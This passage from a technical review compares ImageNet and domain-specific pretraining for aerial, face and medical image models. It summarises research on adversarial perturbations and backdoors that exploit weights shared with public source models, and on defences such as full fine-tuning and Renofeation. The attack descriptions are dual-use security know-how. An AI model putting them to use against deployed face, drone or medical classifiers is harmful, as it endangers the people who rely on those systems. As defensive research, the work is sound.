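Researchers still design small networks specifically for classifying aerial emergency images. *GlimmerNet* (2025) presents one and uses AIDERv2, a larger and more varied successor to AIDER. AIDERv2 has only four classes (earthquake, fire, flood and normal), so scores on the two datasets aren't comparable.

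### Photographs or overhead images?

AIDER covers a small part of remote sensing, the analysis of images from satellites and aircraft. Networks pretrained on ImageNet are common throughout the field. Bai, Tian and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* that developers often retrain only the last one or two layers and get results close to those of full fine-tuning. The alternative is a *geospatial foundation model*, a large network pretrained on overhead images for reuse in many tasks.

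Early comparisons underestimated ImageNet pretraining. In *Revisiting pre-trained remote sensing model benchmarks*, Corley, Dodhia and colleagues (2023) attributed much of this to how researchers prepared the images. EuroSAT, a popular dataset of satellite images showing ten kinds of land cover, has images of 64 × 64 pixels, whereas ImageNet networks usually train on 224 × 224. Enlarging the EuroSAT images adds no information, yet it raised the accuracy of an ImageNet ResNet-50 from 82% to 91%, probably because the network's filters respond to patterns of a certain size in pixels, and the patterns in the original images are too small.

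How the brightness values were scaled mattered even more. Satellites record a wider range of values than ordinary cameras, and researchers often just divided them by 10,000. With the images already enlarged, standardising each colour channel instead, as is usual with ImageNet, raised accuracy from 66% to 91%.

Corley and colleagues mostly measured accuracy with a nearest-neighbour test. The pretrained network turns each image into a list of features, and each test image is given the most common class among the training images with the most similar features. On EuroSAT, the ImageNet model scored higher on this test than SeCo, a model pretrained on satellite images. But when they trained a new last layer instead, SeCo scored higher, with 93.1% against 86.4% on the small images and 96.3% against 93.1% on the enlarged ones. SeCo's lead was therefore about half as large on the enlarged images.

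ImageNet pretraining did better on photographs taken from aircraft, which are closer to drone images. On UC Merced, which has 2,100 aerial photographs in 21 classes, an ImageNet ResNet-50 reached 90.7% in the nearest-neighbour test, while the same architecture pretrained on satellite images reached 85.5%. On RESISC45, which has 45 kinds of scene, the ImageNet network scored 77.5% and the satellite network 73.2%. Scale-MAE, a larger model pretrained on overhead images, scored higher than both on RESISC45, with 85.0%, but lower than the ImageNet network on UC Merced.

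Published scores remained hard to compare. In *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (May 2026), Corley, Lehmann and colleagues audited 152 papers and found 252 cases where at least two papers reported the same model on the same benchmark under nominally the same procedure. The median difference between scores was 0.1 points, but in 47 cases the scores differed by at least five points, and one model's scores on a cashew-plantation benchmark were 30.1 and 62.2. They also found that three quarters of the papers that named their pretraining data used a combination of data that no other paper used, so readers often can't tell whether a better score came from the data or the method.

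Several of the same researchers then ran 100 models themselves through one testing program in November 2026, in *geo-eval-harness* (Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues, 2026). The models included 45 pretrained on overhead data and 53 on natural images. For classification, they froze each model and trained a new last layer, using only the red, green and blue channels. DOFA, a geospatial model, had the best average rank across six datasets, and Meta's DINOv3, pretrained on web photographs, came second. The five best models' mean scores were within 1.2 points of each other, too close to give their order much weight.

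On RESISC45, the dataset in this group most like drone photography, DINOv3 came first with 95.7%. DOFA scored 93.8%, an ImageNet vision transformer of the same size class 93.1%, and the old ImageNet ResNet-50 88.8%. (That ResNet-50 had scored 77.5% in 2023, which shows how much the choice between nearest neighbours and a trained last layer can matter.)

Natural-image models did even better at *segmentation*, which means assigning a class to every pixel, for example to outline buildings. The usual score is mean intersection over union, which is the area where the prediction and the correct answer overlap divided by the total area they cover together, calculated for each class and then averaged. On four datasets of aerial and very sharp satellite images, the best geospatial model scored between 1.5 and 4.0 points below the best model pretrained on ImageNet or from the DINOv3 family.

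### The same recipe on two kinds of image

DINOv3 allows an unusually clean comparison, because Meta trained one version on web images and another on satellite images with nearly identical settings. The satellite version learned from 493 million images at a resolution of 0.6 metres per pixel. *DINOv3* (2025) compares the two at their largest size, seven billion weights, with the pretrained layers frozen:

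| Task | Web images | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| Tree height in France, average error (lower is better) | 2.17 m | 2.02 m |
| Six classification tasks, mean score | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Six segmentation tasks, mean score | 75.9 | 75.0 |
| iSAID, outlining objects from above | 71.4 | 64.8 |
| DIOR, locating objects from above | 80.5 | 76.6 |

Satellite pretraining helped with estimating tree height, which the model has to infer from shading and texture. Web pretraining was better for recognising and outlining objects. The web version was pretrained on more than three times as many images, so the comparison doesn't prove that photographs are better than an equal number of satellite images. A developer can still use it to choose which of the two models to download. Lehmann and colleagues found the same pattern with smaller versions. The web model beat the satellite model by four points on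 RESISC45 and had a slightly better average rank in segmentation.

Some newer results still favour pretraining on overhead images. Google's *Earth AI* (2025) reports that its remote-sensing model improved on an ImageNet vision transformer by 14.93% on average after fine-tuning. That baseline is fairly weak. In Lehmann and colleagues' segmentation tests of 34 models, an ImageNet transformer of the same type had an average rank of 21.3, while DINOv3 with a comparable architecture averaged 6.0. Google also found its model better than DINOv2 overall, so the weak baseline probably doesn't explain all of the advantage.

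The label "remote-sensing model" can also be misleading about where the weights came from. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Instruction Pretraining for Domain-Specific Foundation Models*, took a general model that answers questions about pictures and trained it further on questions about overhead images. The extra training took one day on eight graphics processors. They recommend including some everyday photographs in the training data so that the model keeps its general abilities. The resulting model scored 79.8 on DIOR, close to the score of the much larger DINOv3 version trained on web images, though the two groups' procedures may differ.

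RemoteCLIP is a more extreme case. Its developers continued training CLIP, OpenAI's model of images and captions, on captioned overhead images. *Satellite Pretraining Is Not One Thing* (2026) measured an average cosine similarity of 0.999 between the weight matrices of the two image networks. If corresponding matrices are equally large, that means a change Δ of only about 4.5% of the original weights' size:

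|Δ| ÷ |source weights| ≈ √(2 × (1 − 0.999)) ≈ 0.045

A developer who chooses RemoteCLIP in order to avoid a natural-image source model therefore gets one that is almost unchanged.

### When overhead pretraining is worth it

The clearest advantage of geospatial models is that they can directly use the bands of light that many satellites record but people can't see. On a flood-mapping dataset from the Sentinel-2 satellites, Lehmann and colleagues' best geospatial model scored 88.8, while DINOv3 scored 76.3 with colour images only. Water absorbs infrared light strongly, so an infrared band can show a flood that looks like bare ground in a photograph.

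Most of that gap may come from the extra bands rather than the pretraining. *How do Self-Supervised Remote Sensing Vision Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) adapted an ImageNet-pretrained transformer to take all 13 Sentinel-2 bands by repeating the red, green and blue weights in its first layer. When fully fine-tuned on a tenth of the labelled flood images, the transformer equalled or beat several geospatial models.

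Adding extra bands works badly without fine-tuning. Lehmann and colleagues tried it with 53 frozen natural-image models for classification, and 49 did worse, typically by two points. This makes sense because a frozen first layer processes infrared with weights learned for red, green or blue, and only retraining can correct this.

Ordinary drone cameras have no infrared band, and AIDER's pictures come from news sites and the web as well as from drones. These pictures look more like everyday photographs than satellite tiles do. Natural-image pretraining is therefore a sensible choice, although neither Lehmann and colleagues nor the DINOv3 comparison tested on AIDER. The drone's computer still limits which models are practical. DINOv3's mid-sized transformer needs about 158 billion arithmetic operations to segment one 224 × 224 image, and using more computation may bring only a small gain. In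 one building-mapping test, the best frozen model scored 0.9 points higher than a small DINOv3 network but needed 5.9 times as much computation.

### Recognising a face by comparison

The classifiers described so far choose from a fixed list of classes. Suppose a company used such a classifier in a door lock, with one output for each employee. The company would have to add an output and retrain the network for every new hire, and the network would label any stranger as one of the employees.

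Face recognition systems avoid this by comparing faces. A network turns each photograph into an *embedding*, a list of perhaps 512 numbers, and training arranges these so that photographs of the same person get similar lists. The system measures similarity by the cosine of the angle θ between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It accepts a match if

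cos θ > threshold

To enrol an employee, the company stores the embedding of one photograph. A door lock then compares the visitor's embedding with one stored embedding (*verification*) or with all of them (*identification*), and should find no match for a stranger.

Developers can still train such a network as a classifier if their training data includes enough people. In *Deep Face Recognition*, Parkhi, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2015) trained VGG-Face on 2.6 million photographs of 2,622 celebrities. They used a network design already popular for ImageNet but started from random weights. With that many faces, they did not need features learned from ImageNet. They then discarded the 2,622 outputs and trained a further layer to produce embeddings.

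An ordinary classifier only has to put each training photograph on the right side of a boundary. That isn't enough for strangers, whose photographs may fall anywhere. ArcFace, which Deng, Guo and colleagues introduced in *ArcFace* (2019), makes the training task harder on purpose. The last layer has a direction for each person in the training set, and θⱼ is the angle between a photograph's embedding and person j's direction. If the photograph shows person y, training tries to raise

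e^(s·cos(θᵧ + m)) ÷ [e^(s·cos(θᵧ + m)) + Σ e^(s·cos θⱼ)]

where the sum covers everyone else, s is a scale factor (64 in the paper) and m is a margin of 0.5 radians, or about 29°. Without m, this would be an ordinary classifier's probability for the right person.

The margin is added to the angle between an embedding and the right person's direction during training. If that angle is 40°, its cosine is 0.77, but the formula treats it as 69°, which has a cosine of 0.36. Training therefore keeps pulling the embedding closer even when the network already gives the right answer. This produces a tight cluster for each person with gaps between clusters, and the network tends to arrange new people in the same way.

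Deng and colleagues trained a face recognition model on 5.8 million photographs of about 85,000 people. The model was 99.83% accurate on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a benchmark of news photographs where the task is to decide whether two pictures show the same person. Half the pairs do, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

A company that installs such a model usually doesn't retrain it, because enrolling people only stores embeddings of their faces. Without retraining, Δ is zero in every layer, so the company inherits the whole face model. That model has nothing from ImageNet if its training started from random weights.

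### Where general image models come in

ImageNet weights are more useful for face tasks with limited data or a fixed set of answers. In *DEX*, Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool (2015) estimated people's apparent age with a VGG-16 network pretrained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned it on about half a million celebrity photographs labelled with ages calculated from dates of birth, then on a smaller set labelled with human guesses. The network had 101 outputs, one for each age from 0 to 100. They multiplied each age by its predicted probability and summed the results, so if the network gave 30 and 34 a probability of one half each, the estimate would be 32.

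A face model is usually the more natural starting point for telling a few specific people apart. For example, Wang and colleagues retrained VGG-Face to recognise 65 new people.

Recent large general-purpose models have not replaced face models. In *FRoundation*, Chettaoui, Damer and Boutros (2024) tested the smallest DINOv2 transformer on five sets of face pairs. Without fine-tuning, its average accuracy was 64.7%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning it on photographs of 1,000 people raised accuracy to 87.1%, while the same architecture trained on those people from random weights reached 70.0%, so the general features helped a lot once they were adapted to faces. With much more face data, a larger DINOv2 reached 96.0%, about as accurate as similar networks trained on faces from scratch. As with X-rays, general pretraining helped most when there was little data for the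 new task.

Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models*, used a stricter test. They set each model's threshold so that only one in 10,000 pairs of different people would match, then measured how many genuine pairs it still accepted. These are the results for OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and AdaFace, a specialised face model, on Labeled Faces in the Wild:

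| Picture given to the model | OpenCLIP | AdaFace |
|---|---|---|
| Tight crop of the face | 65.0% | 99.1% |
| Whole photograph | 81.7% | 77.3% |

AdaFace did far better on the tight crops it was designed for. OpenCLIP improved when given more of the picture, which suggests that it relied partly on hair, clothes or background. These are doubtful cues for recognising someone, especially in news photographs, where two pictures of a politician may come from the same event. Still, the two kinds of model seem to use different information. On a harder benchmark, combining AdaFace's scores with those of BLIP, another general model, raised the share of genuine pairs accepted from 72.6% to 83.3% at a limit of one false match in a million.

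### What a two-class face test leaves out

Matsuo and Takemoto's backdoor study includes a face test in which retrained ImageNet networks decide whether a picture from Labeled Faces in the Wild shows George W. Bush or someone else. Bush is a practical choice because he appears 530 times, which is enough to train a small classifier, while most of the 5,749 people in the collection appear only once.

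This test is a reasonable way to check whether a hidden response in an ImageNet model survives retraining on pictures of faces, but it is poor evidence about a door lock or a border gate. The test classifier has a permanent "Bush" output that a trigger can make more likely. An attacker posing as an employee at a door lock has to move an embedding close enough to that employee's stored one to pass a threshold that perhaps one stranger in 10,000 would pass by chance. The employee may even have enrolled after the attacker tampered with the model. A high success rate in the Bush test therefore can't be used to estimate the attacker's chance of getting through the door.

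Face systems also use a different source model. Publishing a tampered ImageNet model doesn't affect a face system trained from random weights. Tampering with a public face model would be more direct, and its users often copy every layer unchanged, which skips the retraining that might weaken the backdoor.

The AIDER test is closer to real practice because developers retrain ImageNet networks on aerial images. But its results are not evidence about a drone that runs ERNet, which does not start from ImageNet weights. Because most AIDER images are normal, a trigger could also hide every fire from the drone while raising the attack success rate only modestly.

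## Can an attacker who knows only the public source model fool models built from it?

An attacker who knows only the public source model can often fool models built from it. When most of the source model's layers were frozen, researchers have fooled the downstream model with most of the images they tried. Full fine-tuning reduces the attack's success, sometimes to almost nothing and sometimes hardly at all. The reduction seems to depend a lot on how much fine-tuning changes the weights.

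### Attacking the copied layers

Because frozen layers are exact copies, an attacker can run a picture through the public model and read off the numbers that the secret model will compute from it, up to the last frozen layer. If f stands for the frozen layers and g for the layers that the developer trained, the downstream model's answer to a picture x is

g(f(x))

The attacker knows f but not g, and can alter x slightly to produce a new picture x′. There are two ways to choose the alteration:

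- In a *targeted* attack, the attacker makes f(x′) nearly equal to f(t), where t is a picture from the class that the attacker wants. Whatever g is, it will then probably give the same answer for both.
- In an *untargeted* attack, any wrong answer will do. The attacker makes f(x′) very different from f(x), so that g has to work from numbers that no longer describe the picture.

If the developer also retrains the copied layers, the model computes a changed version of f. The attack then works only to the extent that the old and new versions still give similar outputs for x′.

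The attack's success depends on targeting the source model's internal features rather than its predictions. Wang and colleagues also tried ordinary adversarial examples, designed to make the source model misclassify images. Fewer than 0.3% of these fooled the downstream models, whose last layers have different classes and decision boundaries from the source model's.

Such attacks don't always fail. In *Headless Horseman*, Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues (2020) pushed pictures towards wrong ImageNet classes and raised the error of a downstream model with frozen layers from 22.10% to 66.19%. That model sorted small photographs into ten classes, which the attack made no use of. The attack probably did better because it kept changing each picture up to a fixed limit, whereas many attacks stop at the smallest change that fools the source model. But random noise of the same strength raised the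 error to 44.38%, so about half of the increase didn't depend on knowing the source model.

### Imitating someone else's features

Wang and colleagues tested the targeted attack on four tasks. For each task, they picked 1,000 random pairs of pictures and altered the first picture in each pair to imitate the features of the second. They kept the changes too small for the researchers themselves to see. For the untargeted attack, they tried imitating five pictures and used whichever gave the closest match.

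| Task | Source model | Frozen layers | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 faces | VGG-Face | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| 1,000 people's irises | VGG16, ImageNet | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| 43 traffic signs | VGG16, ImageNet | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| 102 kinds of flower | ResNet50, ImageNet | None | 1.1% | 37.25% |

Since VGG-Face is not an ImageNet model, the iris result is better evidence here than the face result, at least for targeted attacks. (The iris classifier was so sensitive to noise that almost any alteration produced some error.)

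The table alone doesn't show that freezing layers causes the weakness, because the tasks also differ in many other ways, but a further test supports that explanation. Wang and colleagues imitated features at different depths of the traffic-sign model, and the attack succeeded most often at layer 10, the last frozen layer. Retraining had changed the deeper layers, so the public model no longer predicted their output well.

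Attacks also failed when they imitated features from too early a layer. On faces, targeted attacks succeeded at least 88.4% of the time when they imitated features at layer 13 or later, but only about 1% of the time at layer 10 or earlier. Early layers detect edges, and a faint change to one face can't make its edges match those of another.

An attacker also has to find out which source model the developer used. There are only a few popular ones, and Wang and colleagues found a way to test each candidate with a handful of queries. They made a picture for which the candidate's last copied layer gives outputs close to zero. If the developer used that candidate, the new last layer receives these near-zero values and gives all its classes similar scores. This identified the source of all seven models in which only the last layer was new. It did not work on the traffic-sign and flower models,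 whose developers had retrained more of the network.

### Moving the model away from its source

Since the attack depends on the model's similarity to its source, a developer can try to make the two less similar. Wang and colleagues retrained all layers of the face model with a penalty for features close to those of the source. The success rate of targeted attacks fell from 92.6% to 30.87%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 98.55% to 95.69%. On irises, accuracy rose from 88.27% to 91.0%. Training the face model this way took two hours instead of several minutes.

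The defence did little against untargeted attacks, which still succeeded 91.45% of the time on faces. It would make impersonating a particular employee much harder, because that requires a targeted attack. It would probably help less with a model that outputs only "pneumonia" or "normal", because any successful untargeted attack produces the other answer.

Ordinary full fine-tuning also moves a model away from its source, but it may lose too much accuracy when a developer has little data. On the face task it reduced accuracy to 75.85%. On traffic signs, however, full fine-tuning reached 94.39% and training only the last layer reached 62.51%, so the safer choice was also far more accurate.

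### Without a picture of the target

Wang and colleagues' targeted attack needs a picture of the person to imitate. Rezaei and Liu dispensed with it by exploiting how the last layer works. That layer multiplies each feature by a weight for each person and adds up the results. If one feature x is very large and all the others are near zero, only the weights on that feature matter. The model's odds of choosing person A over person B are then approximately

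e^((weight for A − weight for B) × x)

Suppose the two weights differ by only 0.01. The odds are 1.2 to 1 when x is 20, but about 22,000 to 1 when x is 1,000, at which point the model identifies the picture as person A with near certainty. The attacker doesn't know whose weight is largest, but somebody's must be. So the attacker makes a series of pictures, each driving a different feature very high, and tries them in turn.

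Rezaei and Liu retrained the last layer of VGG-Face to recognize 5 to 20 people. With five people, 87.8% of the crafted pictures made the model name one of them with at least 99% confidence, and with twenty, 79.2% did. The attacker can't choose whom a picture will match. Matching all five people took an average of 48 pictures, and matching all twenty took an average of 413.

Requiring 99% confidence was a poor safeguard even without an attack, because 12.6% of photographs of random strangers also passed. Adding a class for "none of these people" stopped all the strangers, but 78.2% of the crafted pictures still got through. Training this class on more examples reduced the share of crafted pictures that got through to 41.4% at best, and accuracy on the people the model was meant to recognize then fell to 87.7%.

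A simpler check, rejecting any picture whose largest feature value is far above normal, worked much better. For normal faces, that value averaged about 24 and never exceeded 47.22. When Rezaei and Liu limited their attack to a value of 200, only 0.27% of the pictures worked. A strict limit might also reject some real faces.

These pictures differ from the usual adversarial examples because they can start from a blank image and the changes need not be faint, so a guard watching the screen might well notice them. The method also needs a last layer with one output per person. A system that compares embeddings by angle has no such layer, and one enormous number would not make an embedding point the same way as an employee's. Wang and colleagues' method suits those systems better because it copies a real person's features, but their tests, too, used an ordinary classifier.

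### From everyday photographs to aerial images

Bai and colleagues showed that an attacker can prepare universal perturbations for aerial classifiers without any aerial images. They took a public ImageNet model and 5,000 ImageNet photographs, and searched for a single faint pattern that drove a dozen of the model's final features far above their usual values. They then added the pattern to aerial photographs from UC Merced and AID, a larger dataset with 30 scene classes, and tested downstream models on the altered photographs.

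When the downstream model was built from the public ResNet-50, the attack cut its accuracy from 94.48% to 14.35% on UC Merced and from 90.44% to 6.82% on AID. Random guessing would give about 5% and 3%. The attack also worked with randomly chosen features. Using a dozen cut accuracy to 16.38% and 8.18%, and even using one cut it to 20.91% and 10.93%.

The patterns were weaker against other architectures. These are the results for patterns made on ResNet-50:

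| Downstream network | UC Merced, normal | UC Merced, attacked | AID, normal | AID, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.5% | 14.4% | 90.4% | 6.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 93.2% | 33.4% | 89.7% | 19.8% |
| EfficientNet B0 | 90.3% | 44.7% | 85.0% | 23.0% |
| VGG11 | 90.8% | 46.3% | 89.8% | 23.1% |
| MobileNet V3 | 93.8% | 62.2% | 88.9% | 39.5% |
| VGG19 | 91.3% | 66.0% | 87.4% | 47.7% |

An attacker who guesses the wrong source model therefore still does a lot of damage, but much less than one who guesses right. The damage also depends on which public model the attacker uses. For example, patterns made on VGG11 left MobileNet V3 with 72.8% accuracy on UC Merced.

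Two features of the experiment favour the attacker. Bai and colleagues retrained only the last layer of the ResNets and the last three layers of the VGG networks. They also let each pixel change by up to 16 of its 255 brightness levels, about 6% of the range. That limit is twice the one in Abdelkader and colleagues' experiment, where random noise alone did considerable harm. Bai and colleagues compared their patterns with each other but not with random noise, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the strength of the change.

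Kyrkou and Theocharides' VGG16 and ResNet50 disaster classifiers also had frozen ImageNet layers, so they probably have the same weakness. ERNet has no public source model to attack.

### Does full fine-tuning remove the weakness?

The flower result in Wang and colleagues' table suggests that fine-tuning every layer protects a model, since targeted attacks succeeded only 1.1% of the time. But when the researchers followed a tutorial for PyTorch, a popular deep-learning library, and fine-tuned every layer of a network to tell ants from bees, the attack succeeded 87.4% of the time. Training only the last layer gave almost the same figure, 88.0%. They think the weights hardly changed because the tutorial uses short training and a very low learning rate. The task was also easier for the attacker, because with two classes any error counts as a success. The untargeted result on flowers, 37.25%,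 is therefore a fairer comparison, but it is still far below 87.4%.

Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2020), in *Renofeation*, examined the question more systematically. They adapted Rezaei and Liu's method to alter existing pictures and used it on ResNet-18 networks that they had trained on five datasets. The table gives the share of correctly classified pictures that the attack turned into errors:

| Dataset | Only last layer trained | Full fine-tuning | Trained from random weights |
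|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | 96.1% | 89.4% | 6.0% |
| Human actions | 92.5% | 73.8% | 5.8% |
| Indoor scenes | 89.0% | 54.8% | 6.7% |
| Bird species | 96.5% | 50.3% | 6.1% |
| Flowers | 86.4% | 14.1% | 3.0% |

Full fine-tuning helped on every dataset, but it nearly removed the weakness only on flowers. The attack caused fewer errors the further a model's weights or features had moved from the source model's. That fits the result on dogs, because the dog dataset is a subset of ImageNet and a network that already distinguishes those breeds needs little change.

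Chin and colleagues state that the attack could change each pixel by up to 40% of the brightness range, more than six times Bai and colleagues' limit. But the networks trained from random weights classified nearly all of the same altered pictures correctly, so the size of the change can't explain the errors. The table doesn't show how well the attack would work with changes too small to see.

### Fainter changes and early layers

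Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, used a stricter limit of 5% of the brightness range and a single pattern for all pictures. They found that fine-tuning changes the weights of the earliest layers least, so they designed patterns that make the first layer's outputs as large as possible. If fine-tuning leaves the edge detectors largely intact, a pattern that overwhelms them should still work afterwards.

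Wang and colleagues had almost no success at early layers, but they had a harder goal than Ban and Dong. They were trying to imitate a particular face, which takes precise control over every edge. Ban and Dong only wanted to disrupt the picture's features, which any strong disturbance will do.

They fine-tuned three public models on ten tasks, including cars, pets, food and textures. With the pattern added, the average error rate was 72.2% for ResNet-101, 77.8% for ResNet-50 and 95.3% for a vision transformer. The attack mostly failed on some tasks. The fine-tuned ResNet-101 misclassified only 11.4% of house numbers and 14.6% of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

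Two details make the attack look somewhat stronger than it is. The error rates include mistakes the models would have made without the attack. Ban and Dong also saved each pattern at four stages of its preparation and reported the best result, but an attacker without access to the downstream model could not tell which version works best.

Attacks that compute a separate change for each picture do better still. In *Downstream Transfer Attack*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) reported an average success rate above 90% against vision transformers on ten datasets, with changes of at most 10 brightness levels out of 255. They found that the most vulnerable layers depended on how the transformer was pretrained. These were the early layers in a model pretrained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, the middle layers in one pretrained with the DINO method, and the last layers in one pretrained on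 labelled pictures.

They also found that methods such as LoRA, which keep the pretrained weights frozen and train small added components, left downstream models more vulnerable than full fine-tuning did. This is what one would expect if the weakness comes from shared weights. Developers like these methods because they save computing power and storage.

### How much does the attacker need to know?

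In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025), Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues trained 352 downstream models from 21 public ones and made about 20,000 comparisons. In most of these, the attacker retrained a copy of the public model and used it as a surrogate. The attacks were nearly as successful as white-box attacks when the target had frozen layers, but much weaker when the developer had fine-tuned the whole model.

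A simpler attack skipped the retraining and pushed a picture's features in the public model away from their original values. It remained highly effective whether or not the developer had fine-tuned every layer, and it worked better than almost all the surrogates, perhaps because a surrogate's own retraining steers the attack towards details that the target doesn't share.

Arakelyan and colleagues also report that the crude attack beat a strong black-box method, but they allowed that method only ten queries per picture, though they say such methods usually need between a thousand and a hundred thousand. In a more informative test, one attacker had the public weights and another had the full training recipe without the weights. The public weights were at least as useful on average, so keeping the recipe secret offers little protection.

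Adversarial examples often work between models that share no weights, so these results need a comparison with unrelated models. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020) made one in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, using small pictures of digits and objects. Adversarial examples made on another model transferred better to a downstream model when the two were related by fine-tuning than when each had started from random weights. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that shared pretraining strongly affected how well attacks transferred between models that detect faked images. It also warns that a failed attack may mean only that the attacker chose an unsuitable surrogate.

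Most of this work concerns untargeted attacks. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) sets the harder goal of making any model built on a public network give a predictable answer, without knowing the model's task. It counts any other wrong answer as a failure.

### Keeping the features but not the weights

Starting from random weights protects against all attacks that rely on shared weights, but in Chin and colleagues' experiments it lowered accuracy by between 8 and 25 percentage points compared with full fine-tuning. Their alternative, Renofeation, also starts from random weights, but trains the new network to produce features similar to the source model's as well as to give the right answers. To keep the network from matching those features too closely, they randomly drop some features during training and average the weights from many stages of it.

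The attack then caused errors on only 3% to 11% of pictures. Accuracy was about the same as with full fine-tuning or slightly better on four datasets, and 3.7 points lower on the dog dataset. The method needs enough pictures on which to imitate the source model. With a third of the training data, it was 0.8 to 7.7 points less accurate than the most accurate fine-tuning method across all five datasets.

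That comparison method, DELTA, penalises differences between the network's features and the source model's during fine-tuning. This made it the most accurate method on average, but the attack caused more errors on every dataset than it did after ordinary fine-tuning, and three times as many on flowers. A developer who fine-tunes gently to preserve good features can therefore also preserve the source model's weakness to the attack.

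Medical imaging models may be vulnerable in the same way. Raghu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on medical images barely changes the lowest layers of ResNet-50, the layers that Ban and Dong's patterns attack. Neither Ban and Dong nor Chin and colleagues tested on X-rays.

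## Does ImageNet pretraining make medical models easier to fool?

ImageNet pretraining can make a medical model much easier to fool, mainly when the attacker uses a surrogate model that also started from ImageNet weights. The effect was very large for retinal photographs, smaller for chest X-rays and partly reversed for tissue samples. Medical models trained from random weights are also vulnerable, so pretraining is not the only cause.

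To measure the effect of pretraining, researchers have to train the same network twice on the same medical images, starting once from ImageNet weights and once from random weights, and then attack both versions. Much of the work on attacking medical models lacks the version trained from random weights.

### Attacks prepared on a surrogate

Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems*, made this comparison in three medical fields. They trained networks to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, 14 diseases in the ChestX-ray14 collection, and breast cancer that had spread, in small images of lymph node tissue. They used two architectures, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, and trained each one twice from ImageNet weights and twice from different random weights, so that they could use one copy as the target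 and another as the surrogate.

Their attacker can alter the images that reach the target but can't see its weights or send it test queries. The attacker uses the surrogate to work out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the error, then changes the pixels accordingly. One method does this in a single step and the other in 20 smaller ones. No pixel could change by more than 1% of the brightness range, the largest change that still looked subtle to the researchers in images from all three fields.

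These are the AUCs, averaged over both methods and both architectures:

| Architectures | Target's starting weights | Surrogate's starting weights | Retina | Chest X-ray | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | ImageNet | None | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack | Random | None | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same | ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Same | Random | Random | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
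| Same | Random | ImageNet | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Same | ImageNet | Random | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Different | ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Different | Random | Random | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different | Random | ImageNet | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Different | ImageNet | Random | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

When both networks had the same architecture, the attack on chest X-rays lowered the AUC from 0.78 to 0.31 if both started from ImageNet weights, and from 0.75 to 0.48 if both started from random weights. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.50. When the architectures differed, the AUC fell to 0.50 for the pretrained target and to 0.64 for the target that started from random weights.

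On retinal photographs, the pretrained target's AUC fell to 0.00, which means its ranking was completely reversed. On tissue images, pretraining seemed to protect the target when the architectures matched (AUC was 0.61 with pretraining and 0.41 without), but it made little difference when the architectures differed.

These losses depend on the pattern of each perturbation, not just its strength. Bortsova and colleagues randomly shuffled each perturbation's pixels, which keeps its strength but destroys its pattern, and networks trained from random weights then lost at most 0.01 of their AUC at this setting.

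The pretrained retina model was vulnerable because the attacker's surrogate started from the same pretrained weights. In the rows with mismatched starting weights, the retina model kept an AUC of at least 0.80 against a surrogate trained from random weights. If pretraining made networks fragile in general, the model would have done badly against that surrogate too.

The X-ray results are less clear. When the surrogate and target had different architectures, attacks made with a random-start surrogate lowered the pretrained target's performance by 0.19 and the random-start target's by only 0.11, so a pretrained X-ray model may also be somewhat more fragile in itself. When they had the same architecture, however, the pretrained target's performance fell less than the random-start target's, by 0.23 compared with 0.27. The study trained only two networks for each combination of architecture and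 starting weights, so differences this small could be chance.

In practice, an attacker who knows nothing about a hospital's model would probably try an ImageNet surrogate first, because so many developers start there.

### Closer decision boundaries

A model's *decision boundary* separates the images it puts in one class from those it puts in another. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has changed just enough to cross that boundary. Earlier research found that the boundaries of different models tend to lie closer to each other than to the images, so a change that crosses one boundary often crosses the other. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that pretraining brings the boundaries even closer together.

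Pretraining may help attacks transfer between models for two reasons. First, pretrained networks of the same architecture start from identical weights and need less training, so their weights have less opportunity to diverge. Second, pretrained networks may keep some of the same ImageNet features. The first reason can't be the whole explanation, because pretraining also helped attacks on X-rays and retinal photographs transfer between DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3, which don't share starting weights.

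Raghu and colleagues' measurements fit this account. The lower layers of two ResNet-50s fine-tuned from the same ImageNet weights were much more similar than those of two trained from different random weights. But Bortsova and colleagues did not measure the distance between boundaries, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

To support the second reason, they point out that attacks transferred best where pretraining had improved accuracy most. Pretraining raised the AUC by 0.08 on retinal photographs, by 0.03 on X-rays and not at all on tissue images. This pattern rests on three datasets, and one of their later experiments fits it badly. When they trained on fewer tissue images, pretraining slightly lowered accuracy but still made the model more vulnerable.

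### How much do private training images help?

An outside attacker may not have the hospital's training images. To simulate this, Bortsova and colleagues split each collection into two halves with no patients in common, then trained the target on one half and the surrogate on the other. All the networks in this experiment started from random weights.

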